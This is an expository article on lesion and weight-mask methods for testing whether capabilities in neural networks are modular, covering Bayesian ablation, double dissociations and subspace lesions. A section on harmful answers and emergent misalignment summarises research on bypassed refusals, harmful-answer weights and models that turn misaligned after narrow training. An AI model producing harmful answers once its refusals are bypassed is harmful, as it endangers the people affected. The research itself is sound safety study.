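Researchers can estimate how probable each mask is, given that the network performs well, instead of looking for a single mask. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives each mask a probability proportional to its odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the network's accuracy with that mask. A mask with 95 percent accuracy is therefore 19 times as probable as one with 50 percent accuracy.

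Here is an invented example in which either of two units can do the job.

| Units kept | Accuracy | Odds | Probability of the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 95% | 19 | 0.33 |
| First only | 95% | 19 | 0.33 |
| Second only | 95% | 19 | 0.33 |
| Neither | 50% | 1 | 0.02 |

If two units can substitute for each other, training a single mask with a size penalty would keep one and discard the other, which would then look irrelevant. In a distribution over masks, each of the two has a 66 percent chance of being kept, compared with 95 percent for an indispensable unit and 50 percent for an irrelevant one. The chance of discarding both is 2 percent. It would be 12 percent (0.34 × 0.34) if the two choices were independent, and this gap shows that the units are substitutes.

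Nam and colleagues applied the method to a small network that answers 36 kinds of questions about 350 animals. They masked only the 24 units that carry the question type to the rest of the network. To measure how much these units depend on each other, they compared the entropy of the whole distribution (how widely it spreads over different masks) with the sum of the entropies of the individual units. The whole distribution has lower entropy than the sum when units depend on each other, by 9 percent in the example above. In this network the difference averaged 4.6 percent, so the units contributed mostly independently.

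They also compared two ways of measuring how similar two tasks are. The first was the smallest average number of mask entries that must flip to turn one task's distribution of masks into the other's. The second was the correlation between the two tasks' accuracies under the same masks, which is essentially the random-lesion method. The first agreed much better with the similarity of the tasks' activity patterns (a rank correlation of 0.89, against 0.50). This doesn't prove that the first measure is more accurate, because activity patterns aren't ground truth either. The masks also removed different numbers of units, which may have affected the correlations.

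The agreement also depends on how masks are weighted, and fell from 0.89 to 0.66 when accuracy was used instead of odds. The main obstacle to wider use is the number of possible masks, which is 16.8 million for 24 units and doubles with each additional unit. Nam and colleagues suggest sampling masks in larger networks, but acknowledge that this may still be impractical for models with billions of weights. Repeated mask training is a substitute that requires less computation, but it samples only the masks that the training method tends to find.

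### Two halves of the same data

Masks for one capability also vary with the examples used to train them. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* used this kind of variation as a baseline for its judging tasks. It estimated how much each connection between parts of the model affected the rating and kept the 100 or 200 with the largest effects. This method doesn't train masks, but the connections it selects can also depend on the examples. The researchers split each task's examples into random halves, repeated the search on each half and computed the IoU of the two sets of connections. The table gives averages over ten splits for three of their five models.

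| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Sentence similarity | Preferences | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

Suppose the masks for two tasks in the 12-billion-weight Gemma model had an IoU of 0.25, where chance would give less than 0.07. If the tasks were entailment and sentence similarity, this would be far below the IoU between masks learned from two halves of either task's data, so the tasks would clearly use different connections. If they were preferences and reviews, it would be as high as the IoU between two halves of the same task's data, so we couldn't tell the tasks apart.

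The yardstick, which is the overlap between masks learned from two halves of one task's data, depends on the amount of data. For reviews in that model, it rose from 0.22 with 145 pairs of prompts to 0.47 with 500. Splitting the data therefore lowers the yardstick, and comparing it with the overlap between masks learned from two tasks' full datasets favours the conclusion that the tasks share connections. A fair comparison uses half-sized datasets for both.

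The two halves also share their wording. Rewording the instruction changed the connections found about as much as using different data did, but renaming labels in the prompt, such as "Sentence", often changed them much more. The lowest IoU between the original and new versions was 0.18, for sentence similarity in the Qwen model. Two tasks may therefore seem to use different connections partly because their prompts have different labels. The search method matters too. A second way of estimating the effects gave sets whose average IoU with those from the first was 0.42.

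### Using one task's mask for another

Mondorf and colleagues tested their string-editing masks on each other's tasks and often found that one mask could perform another's task but not vice versa. The masks for echoing (copying a string and repeating its last symbol) and swapping could copy, as the repeating mask could, but the copying mask could neither echo nor swap. The mask for deleting the first of two strings could also delete the second, but the mask for deleting the second could not delete the first.

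The obvious explanation is that the harder operation includes the easier one. A model has to copy a string to echo it, while the size penalty removes anything that copying doesn't need. To delete the second string, the model can copy until it reaches the comma and then stop, but to delete the first, it has to find the comma and start copying from there.

But the masks that could do other tasks also tended to be larger. The largest mask, for putting the second string before the first, did well on all four operations that involve two strings. A mask that keeps more of a model that can do all the tasks is more likely to work on another task, whether or not one operation is part of the other. Adding random outputs to the smaller of two masks until they are the same size would help separate the effect of size from the effect of one operation being part of the other.

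The replacement values may also contribute to the one-sidedness. When Mondorf and colleagues tested the copying mask on another operation, they replaced each output the mask removed with its average on copying problems. These averages could cause the rest of the network to copy regardless of the instruction. When they used zeros instead, the pattern disappeared for the operations on single strings.

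They also combined pairs of masks by keeping every output that either mask kept. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Masks combined | Task tested | First mask alone | Second mask alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | 6 | 0 | 78 |
| Repeat and reverse | Copy | 90 | 0 | 80 |
| Swap and reverse | Reverse | 27 | 96 | 45 |
| Swap and repeat | Reverse | 27 | 12 | 56 |
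| Swap and repeat | Repeat | 0 | 86 | 0 |

With two masks combined, the model could sometimes do tasks that it could not do with either mask alone, which Mondorf and colleagues see as evidence of some modularity. But combining masks may simply restore more of a model that could already do all ten operations. Adding the same number of random outputs instead would test this. The last row is harder to explain this way, because restoring part of the model destroyed an ability. The repeating mask may have worked partly by excluding outputs that support other operations. If so, its success depends on what it excludes as well as on the mechanism in the intact model.

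### Controls to report

The judging study also shows why the removal test needs a random comparison. Removing the parts that several judging tasks share lowered the Qwen model's score on questions about clinical knowledge from 78 to 48 percent. Removing an equal number of random attention heads and neuron blocks lowered it to 20 percent, so the first drop doesn't by itself show that the shared parts store medical knowledge. In the 12-billion-weight Gemma model, removing the shared parts lowered the score from 79 to 18 percent, while removing random parts lowered it only to 56 percent.

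Even this comparison is imperfect, because the random parts could come from any other layer, including early layers that most tasks need. Matching the number removed from each layer would be fairer. Three random draws were also too few, because the scores after random removals had a standard deviation of 31 points in the larger Qwen model.

| Control | How to run it | Result that should cause doubt |
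|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Train masks over a network with random weights, with its own search for settings | Similar accuracy, or similar overlap between capabilities |
| Random mask of equal size | Keep, and separately remove, the same number of random weights in each layer, using many draws | Similar accuracy or damage |
| Repeated runs | Change the mask's starting values as well as the order of the examples | Masks for one capability differ as much as masks for two |
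| Split data | Train on separate halves of the examples, and use equally small datasets when comparing capabilities | The two halves give masks that differ as much as masks for two capabilities |
| Removal as well as retention | Remove the mask's weights from the intact network and test several capabilities | The target capability survives, or everything fails |

If there isn't enough computing power to run all five checks, the untrained-network check and the removal test should come first, because a mask over random weights could pass the other three even though the underlying network has learned nothing.

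## Shared weights and shared function

Knowing that capabilities fail together or separately is not enough to tell what the damaged weights were doing, because a network can use one set of weights for two different things or do the same thing with two separate sets. Even if arithmetic and code still form a group after every correction and control, and their masks share far more weights than chance would give, the network may not be doing anything in common for both.

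### One function in two places

A network could have two identical multiplication routines, one for written arithmetic problems and another for working out what a program will print. Damaging either routine would harm one capability and spare the other, producing a perfect double dissociation even though both routines do the same job. Csordás and colleagues came close to this case when they trained a network to perform two separate additions.

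A double dissociation is evidence that two capabilities use separate parts of the network, but not that those parts do different work. The same goes for two masks with little overlap. To find out whether two parts do the same job, a researcher has to compare what they compute, for example by replacing the output of one with the output of the other.

### Two functions in the same neurons

Conversely, capabilities that fail together may have no function in common. Suppose a network needs a number *A* for one capability and a number *B* for another. One neuron outputs *A* + *B* and a second outputs *A* − *B*. Later layers recover *A* as half the sum of the two outputs and *B* as half the difference. If *A* is 3 and *B* is 1, the neurons output 4 and 2.

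| Lesion | Outputs | *A* recovered | *B* recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Set the first neuron to zero | 0 and 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Set the second neuron to zero | 4 and 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Subtract the average of the two from both | 1 and −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Replace both with their average | 3 and 3 | 3 | 0 |

Removing either neuron makes both numbers wrong, so a study that removed single neurons would group the two capabilities together. Each of the last two lesions removes a pattern across both neurons, which makes one number wrong and leaves the other exactly right.

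Removing weights instead of neurons helps only sometimes. The weights that build and read *A* are separate from those that build and read *B*, so a mask could remove one set without the other. But if the next layer copies the two outputs, using one weight for each, then each of these weights carries a mixture of *A* and *B*, and removing it does the same damage as removing the neuron whose output it copies.

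Saha and colleagues looked for such patterns in networks of 256 neurons trained on 11 simple tasks. They concentrated on two tasks that have little in common. One is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to pick the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus neurons, whose output is always positive and has no upper limit, and others used tanh neurons, whose output stays between −1 and 1.

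For each network, the researchers looked for two subspaces (sets of patterns across the neurons), each containing what one task needs. They then removed each subspace at every step while the network worked, and scored the result with an index:

index = smaller of the two intended losses − larger of the two unintended losses

A negative result counts as zero. Suppose removing task A's subspace lowers the score on A by 60 points and on B by 10, while removing task B's subspace lowers the score on B by 50 points and on A by 5. The index is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

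| What the lesion removes | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that vary most in one task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces, with all patterns at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear subspaces, with patterns at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

About 30 percent of the neurons in the tanh networks were specialised, varying much more in one task than in the other, compared with 74 percent in the softplus networks. But removing the specialised tanh neurons did too much harm to the other task. Even searching for the best way to divide the neurons between the tasks raised the index only to 0.08.

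The controls make it unlikely that the search is flexible enough to find subspaces that separate anything. When one task included the other, or both used the same core comparison, the index stayed at or below about 0.05 in every setting. In ten other networks, which had to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, the learned subspaces had an average index of 0.26. The index was 0.001 for random subspaces with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for subspaces trained on shuffled answers.

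The motion and colour networks also show that finding where a network represents something doesn't establish that it relies on that representation. A single direction in their activity predicted the strength of the motion signal well (*R*² = 0.77), but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a point.

Removing neurons is a special case of removing subspaces. A neuron study can therefore show that arithmetic and code are separable, but it can't show that they aren't, because they may use different patterns in the same neurons. As a result, groups from a damage matrix based on neurons or weights can make capabilities look more entangled than they are.

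It is still unclear how often this happens in language models. Saha and colleagues found that grammar and meaning separate much better in subspaces than in neurons, in models with up to 1.5 billion weights. But they tested this by checking which sentences were close together in each subspace, not by removing the subspaces and measuring what the models could no longer do.

### A worked case: harmful answers

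Language models learn to refuse harmful requests, but many can still write a harmful answer when the refusal is bypassed. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked whether this ability depends on a separate set of weights. They mainly studied three models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights.

They estimated how much setting each weight to zero would reduce the probability of a harmful answer, and listed the weights with the largest effects. They then listed the weights that matter most for ordinary instructions, removed those from the first list, and set the remaining weights on it to zero. This removed only 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

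The models then produced far fewer harmful answers, even in tests where they could not refuse. Scores on knowledge, mathematics and code changed little, and instruction following declined most. Removing random weights of similar size from the same matrices had almost no effect. Removing the next weights on the list also reduced harmful answers, but by less, so the set has no sharp boundary.

The researchers also chose weights using only one type of harm, such as malware, and tested the model on another, such as hate speech, leaving out requests that belonged to both. Weights chosen for one type substantially reduced harmful answers of almost every other type. In the 14-billion-weight model, the weights chosen for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially in many layers, while the weights chosen for a type of harm had almost no overlap with those for trivia questions.

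The models could still do most other things, so neither general breakdown nor the loss of a prerequisite that every capability needs can explain this result. But the types of harm could share something narrower than "harmfulness", such as the handling of topics that the model has learned to refuse. There is some evidence for this. After the lesion, the Llama model's refusal rate on harmless questions about financial advice rose from 2.3 to 70.1 percent. The two Qwen models still answered most of these questions, but often apologised first.

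The overlap could also come from a shared style of answer. Orgad and colleagues scored the weights on plain text because the method worked much less well with the markers that normally divide a chat into turns. They suspect that the markers led it to select weights that process the format. Leaving out the markers removes one source of false overlap, but harmful answers of different types may still be written in similar ways.

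A more serious objection to the claim that these weights are separate from those for ordinary tasks is that the method builds in some separation, because it excludes weights that matter for ordinary instructions. Suppose harmful answers depend on 1,000 weights, and ordinary answers depend on 950 of them. The method would select only the other 50. Removing those 50 might stop harmful answers and leave ordinary ones intact, and they would hardly overlap with the weights for any ordinary task. They would look like a separate module, even though 95 percent of the weights behind harmful answers also serve ordinary ones. Orgad and colleagues also tuned the lengths of both lists to reduce harmful answers as much as possible while largely preserving other abilities.

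They accept part of this. They claim only that the weights are necessary for harmful answers, and report that a model with only these weights collapses. Their main reply is that the procedure doesn't produce a clean separation for every target, since it failed on factual knowledge. When they targeted the weights behind correct answers to trivia questions, the ability to write harmful answers declined roughly in step with factual accuracy in all three models.

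The reply is good but doesn't fully answer the objection. Harmful answers need facts, so damage to factual knowledge should impair them even if they also have weights of their own. Many ordinary instructions need facts too, so the rule may have excluded the most important factual weights before the comparison. A fairer comparison would target a narrow, harmless ability, such as writing recipes, and report the overlap before and after excluding the shared weights.

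The objection does little to weaken the finding that different types of harm share weights. Excluding weights for ordinary tasks lowers the overlap with those tasks, but it can't by itself make the sets of weights for malware and physical harm overlap.

### Small overlaps that may still matter

Orgad and colleagues also looked for the weights behind four abilities: writing harmful answers, refusing, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting that it is. No two sets of weights had an IoU above 0.033, and they call the sets largely disjoint. Two equally large sets with an IoU of 0.033 would share about 6 percent of their weights. That overlap is small, but chance would give sets of this size an IoU of about 0.000005.

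The abilities also affected each other more than the overlaps would suggest. For example, removing weights that support refusal made explanations worse. Two abilities can depend on each other even when their most important weights differ, because one may use the other's result or need weights that are less important to it.

A tiny overlap can also be misleading when one set is much larger than the other. The researchers compared two sets of weights that support refusal. The sets were found by different methods, and one is about 2,600 times as large as the other. The researchers report an overlap of 0.02 percent in the Llama model and call it near zero. But if this figure is an IoU, like their other overlaps, it couldn't have been higher than about 0.04 percent even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. An overlap of 0.02 percent would then mean that roughly half of the smaller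 set lies inside the larger one, and the two sets would be poor evidence that the same function can depend on different weights.

A better example comes from their study of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Removing a small set of weights before that training reduced this misbehaviour, and weights chosen for one kind of bad advice often worked for another. Removing the weights behind harmful answers did not reduce it. The two kinds of bad behaviour therefore seem to depend on different weights, even though a single safety test might treat them as one.

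### How training changes the modules

The separation that Orgad and colleagues found depends on how a model was trained. They compared successive versions of OLMo 3 and measured how far they could reduce harmful answers without losing more than 10 points on trivia questions. In tests where the model could not refuse, the reduction was 38.5 percent after training on example answers and 94.1 percent after further training to prefer better answers to worse ones. The versions also differed in their total amount of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. In the Qwen family, separation increased with size, from none at 1.5 billion weights to a clear separation at 14 and 32 billion.

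Shi and colleagues had more control, because they trained their small arithmetic networks from scratch and varied only the penalty on the weights. The median specialisation score in the deepest hidden layer was 0.48 with a weak penalty, rose as the penalty increased, and then levelled off. With a fairly strong penalty, the score also rose during training, from 0.52 in the first saved version of the network to 0.88 in the last, so a study of a half-trained network would have found much weaker modules.

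A penalty on the absolute size of each weight produced small, specialised sets, whereas a penalty on the square of each weight produced larger sets that did their own calculation less well. This is probably because the absolute penalty pushes every weight toward zero with the same force, while the squared penalty pushes in proportion to the weight's size, so many small weights survive. Weight decay, which is standard in training language models, works much like the squared penalty.

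Shi and colleagues also gave one calculation five times as much influence on training as the others. Emphasising *ab* or *a*(*a* + *b*) improved all five calculations and enlarged the set of weights for each. Emphasising *a*² or *b*² improved that calculation at the expense of the others. The size of a module and its overlap with others can therefore depend on what the training emphasised as well as on what the calculations have in common.

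Physical separation inside a network does not guarantee separate functions either. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman connected two blocks of 100 neurons and gave each block a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one block's digit if both digits were odd or both were even, and the other block's digit otherwise. Each block could have specialised in its own digit, because the only information it needed from the other block was whether that block's digit was odd or even.

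Two of the three measures showed the blocks beginning to specialise only when the network had fewer than about 1 percent of the possible connections between them. The third measure, based on weight masks, showed a substantial rise at around 11 percent. All three showed more specialisation with fewer connections, but masks alone would have suggested specialised blocks in networks where the other measures found almost no specialisation.

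### Double dissociations in an undivided network

The traditional argument from a double dissociation to separate modules assumes that the mind consists of discrete components with assigned functions, and that damage can impair one and leave the rest intact. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* describes this as the once straightforward answer to what a functional architecture is. Connectionist modelers then asked whether damage could produce a double dissociation in a network without such components.

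*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) argued that a double dissociation can arise in a network without modules, using a reading network from Plaut's earlier work with Tim Shallice. Bullinaria describes how the network worked in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. It learned to go from the letters of 40 words to their meanings, and from the meanings to their sounds. Extra "clean-up" units corrected meanings that were only approximately right. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones. Cutting connections from the letters mainly harmed abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete words.

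Real patients show both patterns. One could read 55 percent of abstract words and 36 percent of concrete ones, while another could read 13 percent of abstract words and 67 percent of concrete ones. The network processed both kinds of word with the same units, although *Commentary on Thomas* points out that, by standard reasoning, these patterns would imply separate modules. Concrete words benefited more from the clean-up connections because they had more features.

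Bullinaria replies that this is mostly a dispute about the word "module". The two damaged places contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so the double dissociation correctly reveals a difference in the machinery. But naming the machinery after the tests would be a mistake, because the clean-up units correct meanings, and concrete words happen to depend on them more. A group of capabilities in a damage matrix has the same problem, since the tests that define the group may not describe what the shared parts do.

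Bullinaria also argues that many other examples come from networks that are too small. Suppose a neuron's total input is 10. If that total is the sum of 100 contributions of 0.1, losing one hardly matters. If it is the sum of 30 and −20, losing the first changes the total to −20 and reverses the answer, so a single connection acts as a module. As Bullinaria made networks larger, the double dissociations disappeared and left a one-way effect in which items that follow a rule survived better than exceptions. Avoiding the problem took tens or even hundreds of times as many neurons as the task required.

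Even in large language models, which have many neurons, damage to a few important parts can produce strong dissociations that reveal little about how the rest of the network is organised. In one of the models that Bair and colleagues studied, damage to two attention heads caused most of the loss in mathematical ability.

Bullinaria produced a double dissociation in a larger, fully distributed network. The network learned 200 items that followed a rule and 20 exceptions. The exceptions appeared about 30 times as often in training, which roughly offset the advantage the other items had from following the rule. Light damage mostly harmed the items that followed the rule, and heavy damage mostly harmed the exceptions. This shift happened at different rates when removing neurons and when removing connections, so a suitable amount of each gave a double dissociation.

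This takes careful balancing, but real languages are already partly balanced because irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often. A lesion study can guard against this problem by using one type of damage at one dose and testing common and rare items separately.

Chance can also produce double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism whose apparent double dissociations are the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 lesions, and the difference between the losses on two capabilities follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. About 23 lesions will hurt the first capability more than the second by over 10 points, and about 23 will do the reverse. A researcher who reports one lesion from each tail will appear to have found a double dissociation.

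In a neural network, researchers can check whether the differences are noise in the tests by repeating the same lesions and testing them on new items. If the differences remain, those weights do matter more to one capability, although a few such weights don't make a module.

Chater, who studied these networks with Bullinaria, concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, can't reliably reveal the structure of the mind, and that researchers should judge each case on its merits. That seems right for networks too, but networks allow follow-up tests that are impossible with patients.

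### Follow-up tests

In the earlier example, arithmetic and code were grouped together and rhyming was not. Arithmetic and code could decline together because they use the same weights for the same operation, use the same weights for different operations, depend on a common prerequisite, or are both affected by a general breakdown. The table shows which of these explanations a clear positive result from each test would rule out.

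| Test | Positive result | Excludes | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double dissociation at matched severity | One lesion harms arithmetic and code and spares rhyming, and another does the reverse | General breakdown, and any prerequisite that rhyming also needs | Same operation, different operations, a narrower prerequisite |
| Retention | The shared weights and the universal parts are enough for arithmetic and code but not rhyming | General breakdown, and shared weights that supply only a prerequisite | Same operation, different operations |
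| Recombination | A result computed for arithmetic, placed in a code problem, changes the answer as predicted | Different operations at that step | Same operation, a common prerequisite |
| Brief retraining | Retraining on arithmetic also restores code, but retraining on ordinary text restores neither | General breakdown, and entirely different operations | Same operation, a narrower prerequisite |

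A test for double dissociation compares two lesions of similar severity. Severity is best matched on a measure outside the comparison, such as the increase in loss on ordinary text, because matching on total damage makes capabilities look opposed. A researcher can then look inside the shared part by removing subspaces instead of neurons. If removing one subspace harms only arithmetic and removing another harms only code, the part does different work for each. If no such subspaces turn up, a single operation becomes more likely, but the search may have missed them.

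When Shi and colleagues kept only the weights for one calculation, the network could still do that calculation fairly well but did worse on the others. With a moderately strong penalty during training, accuracy on the chosen calculation was close to that of the full network. Accuracy on the others is hard to interpret because the researchers scored each of an answer's seven binary digits separately, and a network that guesses gets about half of them right.

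A language model that keeps only the proposed module will usually fail this test, as Orgad and colleagues' models did. That failure means little, since any capability also needs the parts that handle language in general. The test is more useful if the researcher keeps those general parts and removes only the other specialised ones.

Shi and colleagues combined their separate pieces to compute *a*(*a* + *b*) in two ways. One version added *a* and *b* and passed the result to the multiplication weights. The other calculated *a*² and *ab* separately and passed both to the addition weights. With the two stronger penalties tested, both versions did at least as well as the full network.

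The researchers made recombination easier by rounding each intermediate result to zeros and ones and feeding it back in through the network's normal input. A language model has no such format between its layers, so a recombination may fail only because the pieces are incompatible.

Swapping activity inside the intact model is more direct, because the model's own connections have to use the swapped-in activity. Suppose the shared part holds an intermediate result of 7 during a sum, and an intermediate result of 4 at the same point in a program. If copying the activity from the sum makes the model finish the program as though the 4 were a 7, then the part carries the same kind of information for both. The 7 should be a number the model has to work out, because if it appeared in the question, the swap might only show that both capabilities read numbers in the same way.

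Briefly retraining a damaged network on arithmetic can help show whether arithmetic and code lost the same operation. If they did, code should improve too; otherwise it should stay impaired. Improvement in code is the clearer result, because code may also stay impaired if the network relearns arithmetic in a new place that code can't use. Giving the same retraining to a network that never had the capability provides a useful comparison. If the damaged network learns much faster, it has probably kept much of what the capability needs.

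Orgad and colleagues found that further training largely restored the ability to write harmful answers, which suggests that the lesion had left most of the underlying knowledge in place. But recovery was incomplete. Some retrained models produced answers with the form of harmful content but no usable substance, which would have passed for full recovery in a test of form alone.

Retraining can also change the pattern of damage. Bullinaria found that networks usually relearn first what they learned first, which tends to strengthen an existing dissociation. When frequency and regularity have opposite effects, retraining can turn a double dissociation into a single one, or the reverse. Researchers should therefore measure every capability before and after retraining, and keep the removed weights at zero throughout so that the network can't rebuild them.
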